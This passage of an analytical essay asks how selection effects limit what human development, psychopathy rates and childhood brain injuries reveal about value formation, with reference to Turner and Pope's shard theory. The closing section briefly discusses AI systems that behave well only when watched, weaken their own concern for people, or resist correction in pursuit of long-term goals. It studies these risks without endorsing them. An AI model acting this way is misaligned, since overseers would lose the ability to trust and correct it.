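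The filter also does not favour kindness in general. A group needs its members to cooperate with each other, but it can survive while they treat outsiders cruelly, and cruelty may help it take land. The filter could therefore explain why loyalty within groups is common, but not why anyone cares about foreigners or animals. It is uncertain how strongly the filter has acted in human history, because groups that disappeared long ago left little evidence of what their members wanted.

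### Species that never ask

Many invertebrates die before they see their offspring, so they cannot teach them anything. A clever species that lived this way, or whose members took no interest in what others knew, might never build up enough knowledge to ask where its values came from. We can observe many animals on Earth that don't ask this question, but we could not have found that our own species was one of them.

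An outside observer could have visited Earth and found clever animals but nobody who wondered about values. Her evidence would not be missing such cases, as ours is, so this filter is anthropic.

Suppose that on one hypothesis, half of all planets with clever animals produce a species whose values lead it to reflect, and on another, only one in 200 does. If the visitor chose Earth in advance and found us here, she would favour the first hypothesis by 100 to 1. Whether we should agree with her depends on whether we accept the self-indication or the self-sampling assumption, as it did for the evolution of intelligence. Considering values doesn't make it easier to choose between them.

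The selection effect applies only to the values that reflection requires. These probably include some curiosity, some trust in what others say and enough care for the young to teach them, but nobody has a complete list. Concern for dogs or distant strangers is not obviously required, since a species could presumably study its own values without either, just as we could have existed without bats that echolocate.

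This filter applies to the species, not to each child. Our ancestors had to develop values that made reflection possible, but a psychologist's existence doesn't depend on how the children in her study turn out, so she can record cases where a child never comes to care about other people. Some children may still be missing from her sample because they died or because nobody enrolled them, but she can use ordinary methods for missing data to address this.

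### What we call human values

The last filter does not remove anyone. If people had come to value quite different things, they would presumably have called those "human values" too, so "Human development produces human values" would be true however development went. Like Broad's law about every "fish that I can catch", the claim is true because of how it is worded. It therefore has a probability of 1 on every hypothesis about value formation and supports none of them.

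The objection came up in an online discussion of the ideas behind shard theory. One participant had argued from the fact that the only kind of process known to have produced human values is learning that led to something other than what it rewarded. A critic replied that human values were not the target of this process, only what it happened to produce. A gun that can fire one bullet can probably fire another, but that is no reason to expect the second to hit the same spot.

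Suppose a process has a thousand equally likely outcomes. Whichever one occurs, we can say afterwards that the process produced it. But a second, independent run has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing the same outcome. The critic is right that we can learn almost nothing about the second result from a first result identified only afterwards.

Turner and Pope rely on learning within a lifetime, not on evolution. This answers part of the objection, because billions of children have gone through that process and we can compare the results. If we draw up a list of common values from one group of people, another group may or may not share them, so agreement between the groups is a real finding. But children have similar genes and bodies and grow up among other people, so a different kind of mind might not share those values.

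How much agreement we find depends on how we describe the values. One defender of shard theory imagined a version of you who grew up with the rewards for scuttling spiders and small fluffy animals swapped, and thought the two of you would mostly get along. You would share the value "being fond of some kind of animal" but not "being fond of rabbits". If the description is vague enough, almost any person would count as a success.

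The label can also shift over time. Before contraception separated sex from having children, people might have disagreed about which of the two they really valued. Many people today may think that sex was what mattered all along. They are judging the change by the values they have after it, so to them it looks as though nothing important was lost.

People can also use the label to exclude exceptions. If we call a man who cares about nobody "inhuman" and leave him out when we describe human values, our description contains fewer failures. In the formula for adults, this has the same effect as setting r to zero, except that the man is still alive and an observer who didn't use our label would still find him. We can avoid this by deciding what counts as a failure before looking at the cases, and then counting everyone who meets that description.

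## Which conclusions about value formation survive these filters?

Hidden failures weaken some conclusions much more than others. Because people care about one another, we might infer that some process produces minds that care, that researchers can learn how it works by studying living people, that such processes are common or easy to find, or that this one still works when disturbed. The first conclusion holds however many failures are hidden, but those failures matter a great deal when we estimate how common such processes are.

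### Whether such a process exists

If one person cares about another, some process led to that, even if a thousand other developments failed and left no trace. A selection rule can hide those failures, but it can't turn them into successes. This conclusion also isn't true only because of how we use the label "human values", since we can define caring about someone else's welfare without first looking at what people value.

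It is still possible that people only act as if they care about others. A critic of the ideas behind shard theory pointed out that most people act in ways that protect their relationships and influence, which is useful whatever they value. Even someone who cared about nobody would usually have good reasons not to kill anyone. The critic suggested looking at what people do when nobody can impose lasting consequences on them, but records of such situations are rare, and the people who seek them out may be unusual.

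Ordinary decency is not proof of concern for others, but one clear case is enough to show that such concern exists. Some people give up foods they enjoy for the sake of animals, which can't repay them or take revenge. One vegan in the discussion of Turner and Pope's first essay wrote of giving animals the same moral importance as human children. Some vegans may also want their friends' approval, but it is hard to believe that none of them cares about animals.

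### What living people can show

The filters remove people, but they don't distort how values form in those who remain. A psychologist who watches a child grow fond of a dog is observing that process directly. Pope adds that researchers can observe and even experiment on this learning today, whereas they know little about the conditions in which human values evolved.

Turner says a useful explanation would name the inborn rewards involved, the childhood experiences in which they act, and the concepts a child must already have for those rewards to strengthen the right thoughts. He says he can fill in only parts of it so far.

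Studies of brain injury may supply other parts. In *Ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions disrupt learning to reward others*, Gueguen, Cutler and colleagues (2025) tested 28 adults with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead near the midline of the brain. They compared them with 21 people who had damage elsewhere in the brain and 124 who had none. Participants chose repeatedly between two symbols, one of which earned points 75% of the time and the other 25%. In some rounds the points became money for the participant, in others they became money for a stranger, and in the rest they were worth nothing to anyone. The participants believed that the stranger was not expecting the money and would receive it anonymously, so they had little reason to hope for a favour in return. (The stranger was actually working for the researchers.)

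The patients with ventromedial damage had particular difficulty learning for the stranger. Relative to the rounds in which nobody benefited, they were less accurate in these rounds than both other groups. Yet their answers to an empathy questionnaire were no different, so the questionnaire alone would not have revealed the problem. Many of the same researchers had already concluded in *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation* (Lockwood, Cutler and colleagues, 2024) that people need this region to be motivated to help others.

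These experiments show that we can study the mechanism in living people. But they tested adults learning which symbol earns a reward, and a child may come to care about others in a different way.

Studies of living people can also miss causes that hardly vary among them. Suppose children come to care about others only if their inborn pleasure in company is above 20 on a scale of 100, and everyone who reaches adulthood scores between 40 and 80. Nobody would care about others without this pleasure, but a survey of adults would find that those with more of it are no more likely to care, and a careless researcher might conclude that it is unimportant.

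Pope accepts that inborn rewards matter in this way. When a reader of one of his essays asked about a snake with human-level intelligence raised in human society, Pope answered that it would probably learn to value very different things than a person with the same experiences would, because it would lack human-like reward circuits. We can therefore learn from people how caring develops in a learner with roughly human rewards, but much less about how it develops in a learner without such rewards.

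### One recipe and many loaves

Pope emphasises that there are billions of people, each with a slightly different brain and upbringing, whereas our species evolved only once. He treats each person as a separate piece of evidence about how rewards lead to values. This is reasonable for estimating how reliably human development produces people who care. But people inherited nearly the same way of learning from common ancestors, so they are not independent trials of whether learning processes in general lead to caring.

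Suppose any design for a learning mind either reliably produces concern for others or never does. On one hypothesis, half of all possible designs produce it; on another, only one in a million does. If two children had designs drawn independently at random, finding that both care about others would favour the first hypothesis by 250 billion to 1. If they share one design, the ratio is 500,000 to 1, and examining eight billion children with that design would not raise it.

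Even 500,000 to 1 is too high, because the design of human ancestors came from natural selection among many variations over a very long time, not from a single random draw. If a species also needs some concern for others before it can ask where its values come from, the self-sampling assumption may reduce the ratio to 1, as it did for the evolution of intelligence.

This affects one of Pope's more optimistic arguments. He says that reward circuits cannot detect compassion and can only reward actions that compassion probably caused. He calls this approach very crude and concludes that, since it works in people, the problem can't be that hard. But a method that works may still have been hard to find, just as a lock with a million combinations takes only seconds to open once someone knows the right one.

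Evolution may also have selected which things people learn to value. In the discussion of Pope's essay, one reader suggested that, after millions or billions of attempts, evolution had ended up with targets that were easy enough to instil and good enough for survival. Another reader, who was more hopeful, argued that we should expect evolved creatures to have values that are easy to learn, since food, sex, love and revenge all give people frequent feedback during their lives.

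If both readers are right about the facts, people's success in learning their usual values is weak evidence about how easily a learner could acquire a value someone else chose. If only ten of a thousand possible values were easy to learn, and evolution kept only those ten, we would still see learning succeed every time.

An animal that had evolved concern for others independently of our ancestors would be better evidence, because it would be a second trial. Octopuses were useful evidence about intelligence for the same reason.

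### Disturbances that selection has already screened

Sensitivity to starting conditions is one of the properties Turner most wants to understand. He asks how badly the values of two minds would conflict if they began with slightly different rewards or ways of learning. If such small differences usually led to serious conflict, an engineer who copied human development only approximately would probably get the wrong result.

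Natural selection can make the process by which people come to care about others look far more tolerant of disturbance than it is. People begin with somewhat different genes and reward circuits, and most still come to care about someone, but selection has been removing harmful variations for many generations. Suppose four in ten possible disturbances prevent concern for others, and selection leaves only one in twenty of these. By the formula for adults, only about 3% of the disturbances we find in living people would be harmful, compared with 40% of all possible disturbances.

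Evolution may also have made development tolerant of disturbances our ancestors often met, such as hunger or a missing parent. This tolerance would be real, but we could not assume that it extended to disturbances they never met.

Pope's best example is again people born blind, who develop ordinary human values even though they go without any innate rewards that depend on sight. He argues that blindness was so harmful to our ancestors that evolution probably had no chance to adapt value formation to it. He concludes that value formation cannot depend on delicate settings.

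This is good evidence that people can learn to care about others without sight. It is weaker evidence about other changes, because a blind child still hears voices, enjoys being held and feels pain. The child has lost one way of detecting people, but the rewards for being with them may be intact. To test whether those rewards matter, we need cases where the rewards, or the brain's way of learning from them, differ.

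### How common psychopathy is

Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose features include a lack of remorse, shallow emotions and disregard for social and moral rules, sometimes hidden by charm. It is closer than most diagnoses to a failure to care about other people. People with psychopathy can grow up and live among others, so a survey of adults should find many of them.

*Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) combined 15 studies, with 16 samples and 11,497 people. It left out studies of prisoners and patients. Several of the studies used a version of the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), in which a clinician scores 20 items after an interview and a review of records. Most of the others used self-report questionnaires.

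| Samples | Estimated prevalence | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 samples | 4.5% | 1.6–7.9% |
| Assessed with a version of the PCL-R | 1.2% | 0–3.7% |
| Assessed in other ways | 5.4% | 1.9–9.5% |
| People in the community | 1.9% | 0–5% |
| University students | 8.1% | 5.7–10.6% |
| Employees of certain organisations | 12.9% | 3.2–24.7% |
| Men | 7.9% | 1.6–15.8% |
| Women | 2.9% | 0.5–5.9% |

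Estimates from individual samples ranged from 0 to 21%, and the figure for employees comes from only three studies with 668 people. Much of the variation comes from how researchers define psychopathy. Most of the evidence suggests that it is an extreme form of ordinary personality traits, not a separate category, so the rate depends on where researchers set the cutoff. Sanz-García, Peña Fernández and colleagues (2022), in *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults*, applied six definitions to the same 682 people and found low rates with all of them.

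Leaving out prisoners probably makes little difference to the estimated rate of psychopathy. In North American samples, 15.7% of male prisoners met the usual PCL-R threshold. If one adult in 200 were in prison and 15.7% of them had psychopathy, including them would raise an estimate of 1.2% only to about 1.3%. Early deaths would not make much difference either. Even if half of all children who would develop psychopathy died before adulthood, a rate of 1.2% among adults would correspond to 2.4% of children, and 4.5% would correspond to 8.6%.

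So human development today usually produces people who do not meet these definitions. Not all of these people care deeply about strangers, since someone can fall well below the threshold and still be selfish. The PCL-R also counts juvenile crime and parole violations, which are not the same as indifference to others.

The critic who doubted whether decent behaviour shows concern for others also warned against counting every result as a success. If we treat widespread empathy as a success, rare psychopathy as an exception and widespread laziness as part of normal human values, hardly anything could count as a failure. A trait both common and terrible might have destroyed the society that had it, so we would rarely see one.

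The psychopathy figures could have turned out differently. A society could presumably last if 10% of its adults met the strict PCL-R definition, and a rate that high would have been evidence against reliable value formation. The actual estimate is lower, which is evidence that value formation is reliable. But we can't tell how much of this reliability any similar process would have, and how much exists only because selection removed people in whom the process went wrong.

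### Injuries in early childhood

Accidents help with this question because children don't inherit them. Natural selection can remove genes that damage a brain region, but it can't prevent accidents such as a car hitting a child. An injury after birth can therefore disturb development in ways that genetic variation among living people does not.

The best-known cases come from a 1999 report by Steven Anderson and colleagues at the University of Iowa, who examined two young adults with early damage to the prefrontal cortex. One was 15 months old when a vehicle ran over her, and the other was three months old when surgeons removed a tumour from his brain. Both had normal intelligence. They grew up in stable homes with college-educated parents, and their siblings behaved normally, so upbringing is an unlikely explanation for what followed.

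The woman seemed to recover within days, but by age three she hardly responded to punishment. As a teenager she stole, lied and attacked people, and she later dangerously neglected her baby. The man had milder difficulties as a child, but after leaving school he ran up large debts, stole and sometimes assaulted people. Neither showed guilt or had lasting friends. When asked about moral dilemmas, both reasoned mainly about how to avoid punishment, which is typical of ten-year-olds.

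Anderson's team had also studied more than 25 people who suffered similar damage in adulthood. These patients often made bad decisions, but they generally did not steal or attack anyone, and they could still explain social rules. The region may therefore matter more for acquiring concern for others than for keeping it.

The University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical for moral competency* (2014) describes a later study that supports this. Researchers asked patients whose ventromedial damage occurred by age 16 to judge 50 imaginary situations. In some, a person could gain by breaking a moral rule, for instance by harming an annoying boss. Patients with early damage approved of such acts more often than anyone else, and those injured before age five approved most often. People injured as adults rarely approved and answered much as healthy people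 did.

The patients with early damage usually approved of lying to protect other people from physical harm, as the comparison groups did. The researchers concluded that these patients appreciated other people's welfare but gave it too little weight against their own interests. This looks more like a partial failure of value formation than a complete absence of concern.

*Unravelling moral cognition in acquired brain injury* (Lloyd, Montoya and colleagues, 2021), a review of 27 studies, reports only eight such patients. Both Iowa studies came from the same university, so their samples may overlap. Several studies of other children and adolescents also found less mature moral reasoning after brain injury. The largest compared 43 injured young people with 93 healthy ones. Another study found no difference between 25 injured and 26 healthy young people, but groups that small would usually reveal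 only a large difference. Lloyd and colleagues conclude that, overall, earlier damage leads to greater impairment.

That is unusual, because young brains often recover better than adult ones. *The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability* (2020), another review, cites evidence that earlier damage has less severe effects on general thinking but more severe effects on social and moral reasoning. Anderson and colleagues compared the two Iowa patients with people who lost the entire left half of the cortex at about the same age. As adults, those people seemed to have smaller problems with language than the Iowa patients had with social life. Anderson and colleagues warn that it is hard to compare such different abilities.

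Selection effects in records of brain injury also make the damage look worse. Two adults in a 1990 report had suffered prefrontal damage at seven days and four years of age, and doctors noticed them because of their severely abnormal behaviour. Children who recovered well from similar injuries might never have seen a specialist. Suppose 100 children have such an injury and 20 of them develop severe problems. If specialists hear of ten of these 20 but only two of the other 80, ten of the twelve known patients, or 83%, will have severe problems. The later Iowa study reduced this bias by choosing patients according to where and when the damage occurred.

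Brain malformations present at birth have passed a stricter filter, because a foetus with a more extensive malformation may not survive. *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* (Boes, Grafft and colleagues, 2011) described a 14-year-old boy who had neurological and psychiatric problems and a malformation confined to the left ventromedial prefrontal cortex. A single case can't show how often such a malformation affects values.

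These injuries show that some disturbances can disrupt human value formation, even when a child has normal intelligence and a good home. But Turner's question is about small differences, and losing part of the brain is a large one, so the injuries don't tell us whether value formation tolerates small ones. Pope expects that slightly increasing the rewards for being with dogs would produce someone who likes dogs a little more, not someone obsessed with them. The injury studies don't contradict this. The ordinary variation between people fits it, but selection has already screened that variation.

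### Ten bits from the typical person

Some people care far more about others than most do. In the discussion of Turner and Pope's first essay, one defender of their approach saw this as a reason for optimism. Choosing the most caring person out of a thousand takes only about ten bits of selection, since each bit halves the number of candidates. The defender thought that people would differ much less if human development had already reached the limit of how caring a mind can be. If we understood what makes some people unusually caring, we might therefore be able to strengthen it.

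The arithmetic is correct, but the ten bits measure how rare such a person is among existing people, not how hard it would be to build a similar mind. The count starts from a typical human. If only one learning design in a million produced typical human concern for others, finding such a design by chance would take about 20 bits on top of the ten. Nobody knows the actual fraction, because we have never sampled learning designs at random.

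Choosing the most caring person also requires a way to recognise them. Suppose that concern for others follows a normal distribution. The most caring of a thousand people will typically be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average. If we rely on a test whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 with actual concern, the person with the highest score will be only about 1.6 standard deviations above the average in concern. About one person in 19 is at least that caring, so ten bits of selection on the test produce a little over four bits of selection on actual concern.

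Some high scores may also be false. At a rate of 1.2%, a thousand adults would include about twelve with psychopathy. If one of them could use charm to get a perfect score, we might select the worst candidate instead of the best.

Further selection brings smaller gains. The most caring of a million people would be about 4.9 standard deviations above the average, so the second ten bits would add about half as much as the first ten. The limit for selection among living people is about 33 bits, which would pick one person from everyone alive.

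The defender's main idea does not depend on choosing from an ever larger crowd, because researchers could try to strengthen the causes of unusual caring directly if they found out what those causes are. The differences between people show that such causes exist, but not that a cause would keep working if engineers made it much stronger than it is in any living person.

### From people to other learners

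The hardest question is whether the human process would work in an artificial learner. One critic, who attributes human kindness partly to people having similar power, pointed out that the strong may one day fall ill, which gives them a reason to support a rule that everyone has equal worth. People who accept this rule may then extend it to those who have never had power. But a rule can be extended in many ways, and the critic thought the result would depend heavily on circumstances.

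An AI that never expected to be weak would have no such reason to support the rule. The critic also doubted that a person would be kind if they had held absolute power all their life and learned to end every conflict by destroying their opponents. A defender of Turner and Pope agreed that such a person probably wouldn't be kind, but pointed out that loving parents have great power over their children.

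The example of parents does not fully answer the objection. Parents are more powerful than their children, but every parent was once a small child who depended on other people. Their example shows that concern for others can continue after someone gains power over them. No human example can show that it can form in someone who has always been powerful, because everyone starts life weak.

Turner answered the objection that machines will not face the evolutionary pressures that produced human empathy by arguing that the same reasoning would imply aircraft cannot fly. The aircraft example refutes the claim that a machine can have only the abilities its ancestors were selected for. But aircraft designers could measure lift, and bad wings usually failed visibly. Nobody has an equally good measure of whether a mind cares about people, and an AI might behave well only while someone was watching.

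Another critic pointed out that people interfere with their own feelings. Some take MDMA to feel more love, and armies have given soldiers drugs to make them feel less. An AI might find it much easier to alter its own feelings. Turner suspected that this objection treated reward as something the learner wants, whereas in his account reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it. His answer helps explain why a learner might not chase its own reward signal, but not what would stop an AI from weakening its concern for people if this helped it achieve something else.

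Pope also answers the pessimists' argument from evolution by pointing out that early humans had no concept of genetic fitness. None of them could have valued it, so selection had no people who valued it to favour. A learner that already has the right concept might acquire the corresponding value much more easily.

In a December 2025 talk, an Anthropic researcher, speaking only for himself, applied a similar point to recent AI systems. They learn from large amounts of human writing, so human ideas of good and bad can shape their motives. He still finds it plausible that their motives will be strange, because the systems are built so differently from people and have behaved oddly in some tests. But he thinks anyone who counts this odd behaviour as evidence of danger should also count the times a system behaves well. Odd behaviour attracts more attention, so the best-known examples are not a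 random sample.

He also questions whether an AI needs human-like values at all. An image classifier can mistake an altered picture of a gorilla for a school bus and still be useful. Similarly, an AI with strange motives might follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. He would not trust a human with unlimited power either, so he would rather build systems that people can correct than systems with values good enough to be trusted with that power. This would make it less important to copy human concern for others, but an AI that pursues long-term goals may have a reason to resist correction, whatever those goals are.

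In his essay, Pope gave human learning about 60% of the weight in predicting how an AI's values would relate to its training, and evolution about 4%. In a later note, he said he had shifted much of the weight to results from AI systems themselves. Such results can avoid some of the filters on human evidence, because researchers can train many systems from different starting points and record every failure.
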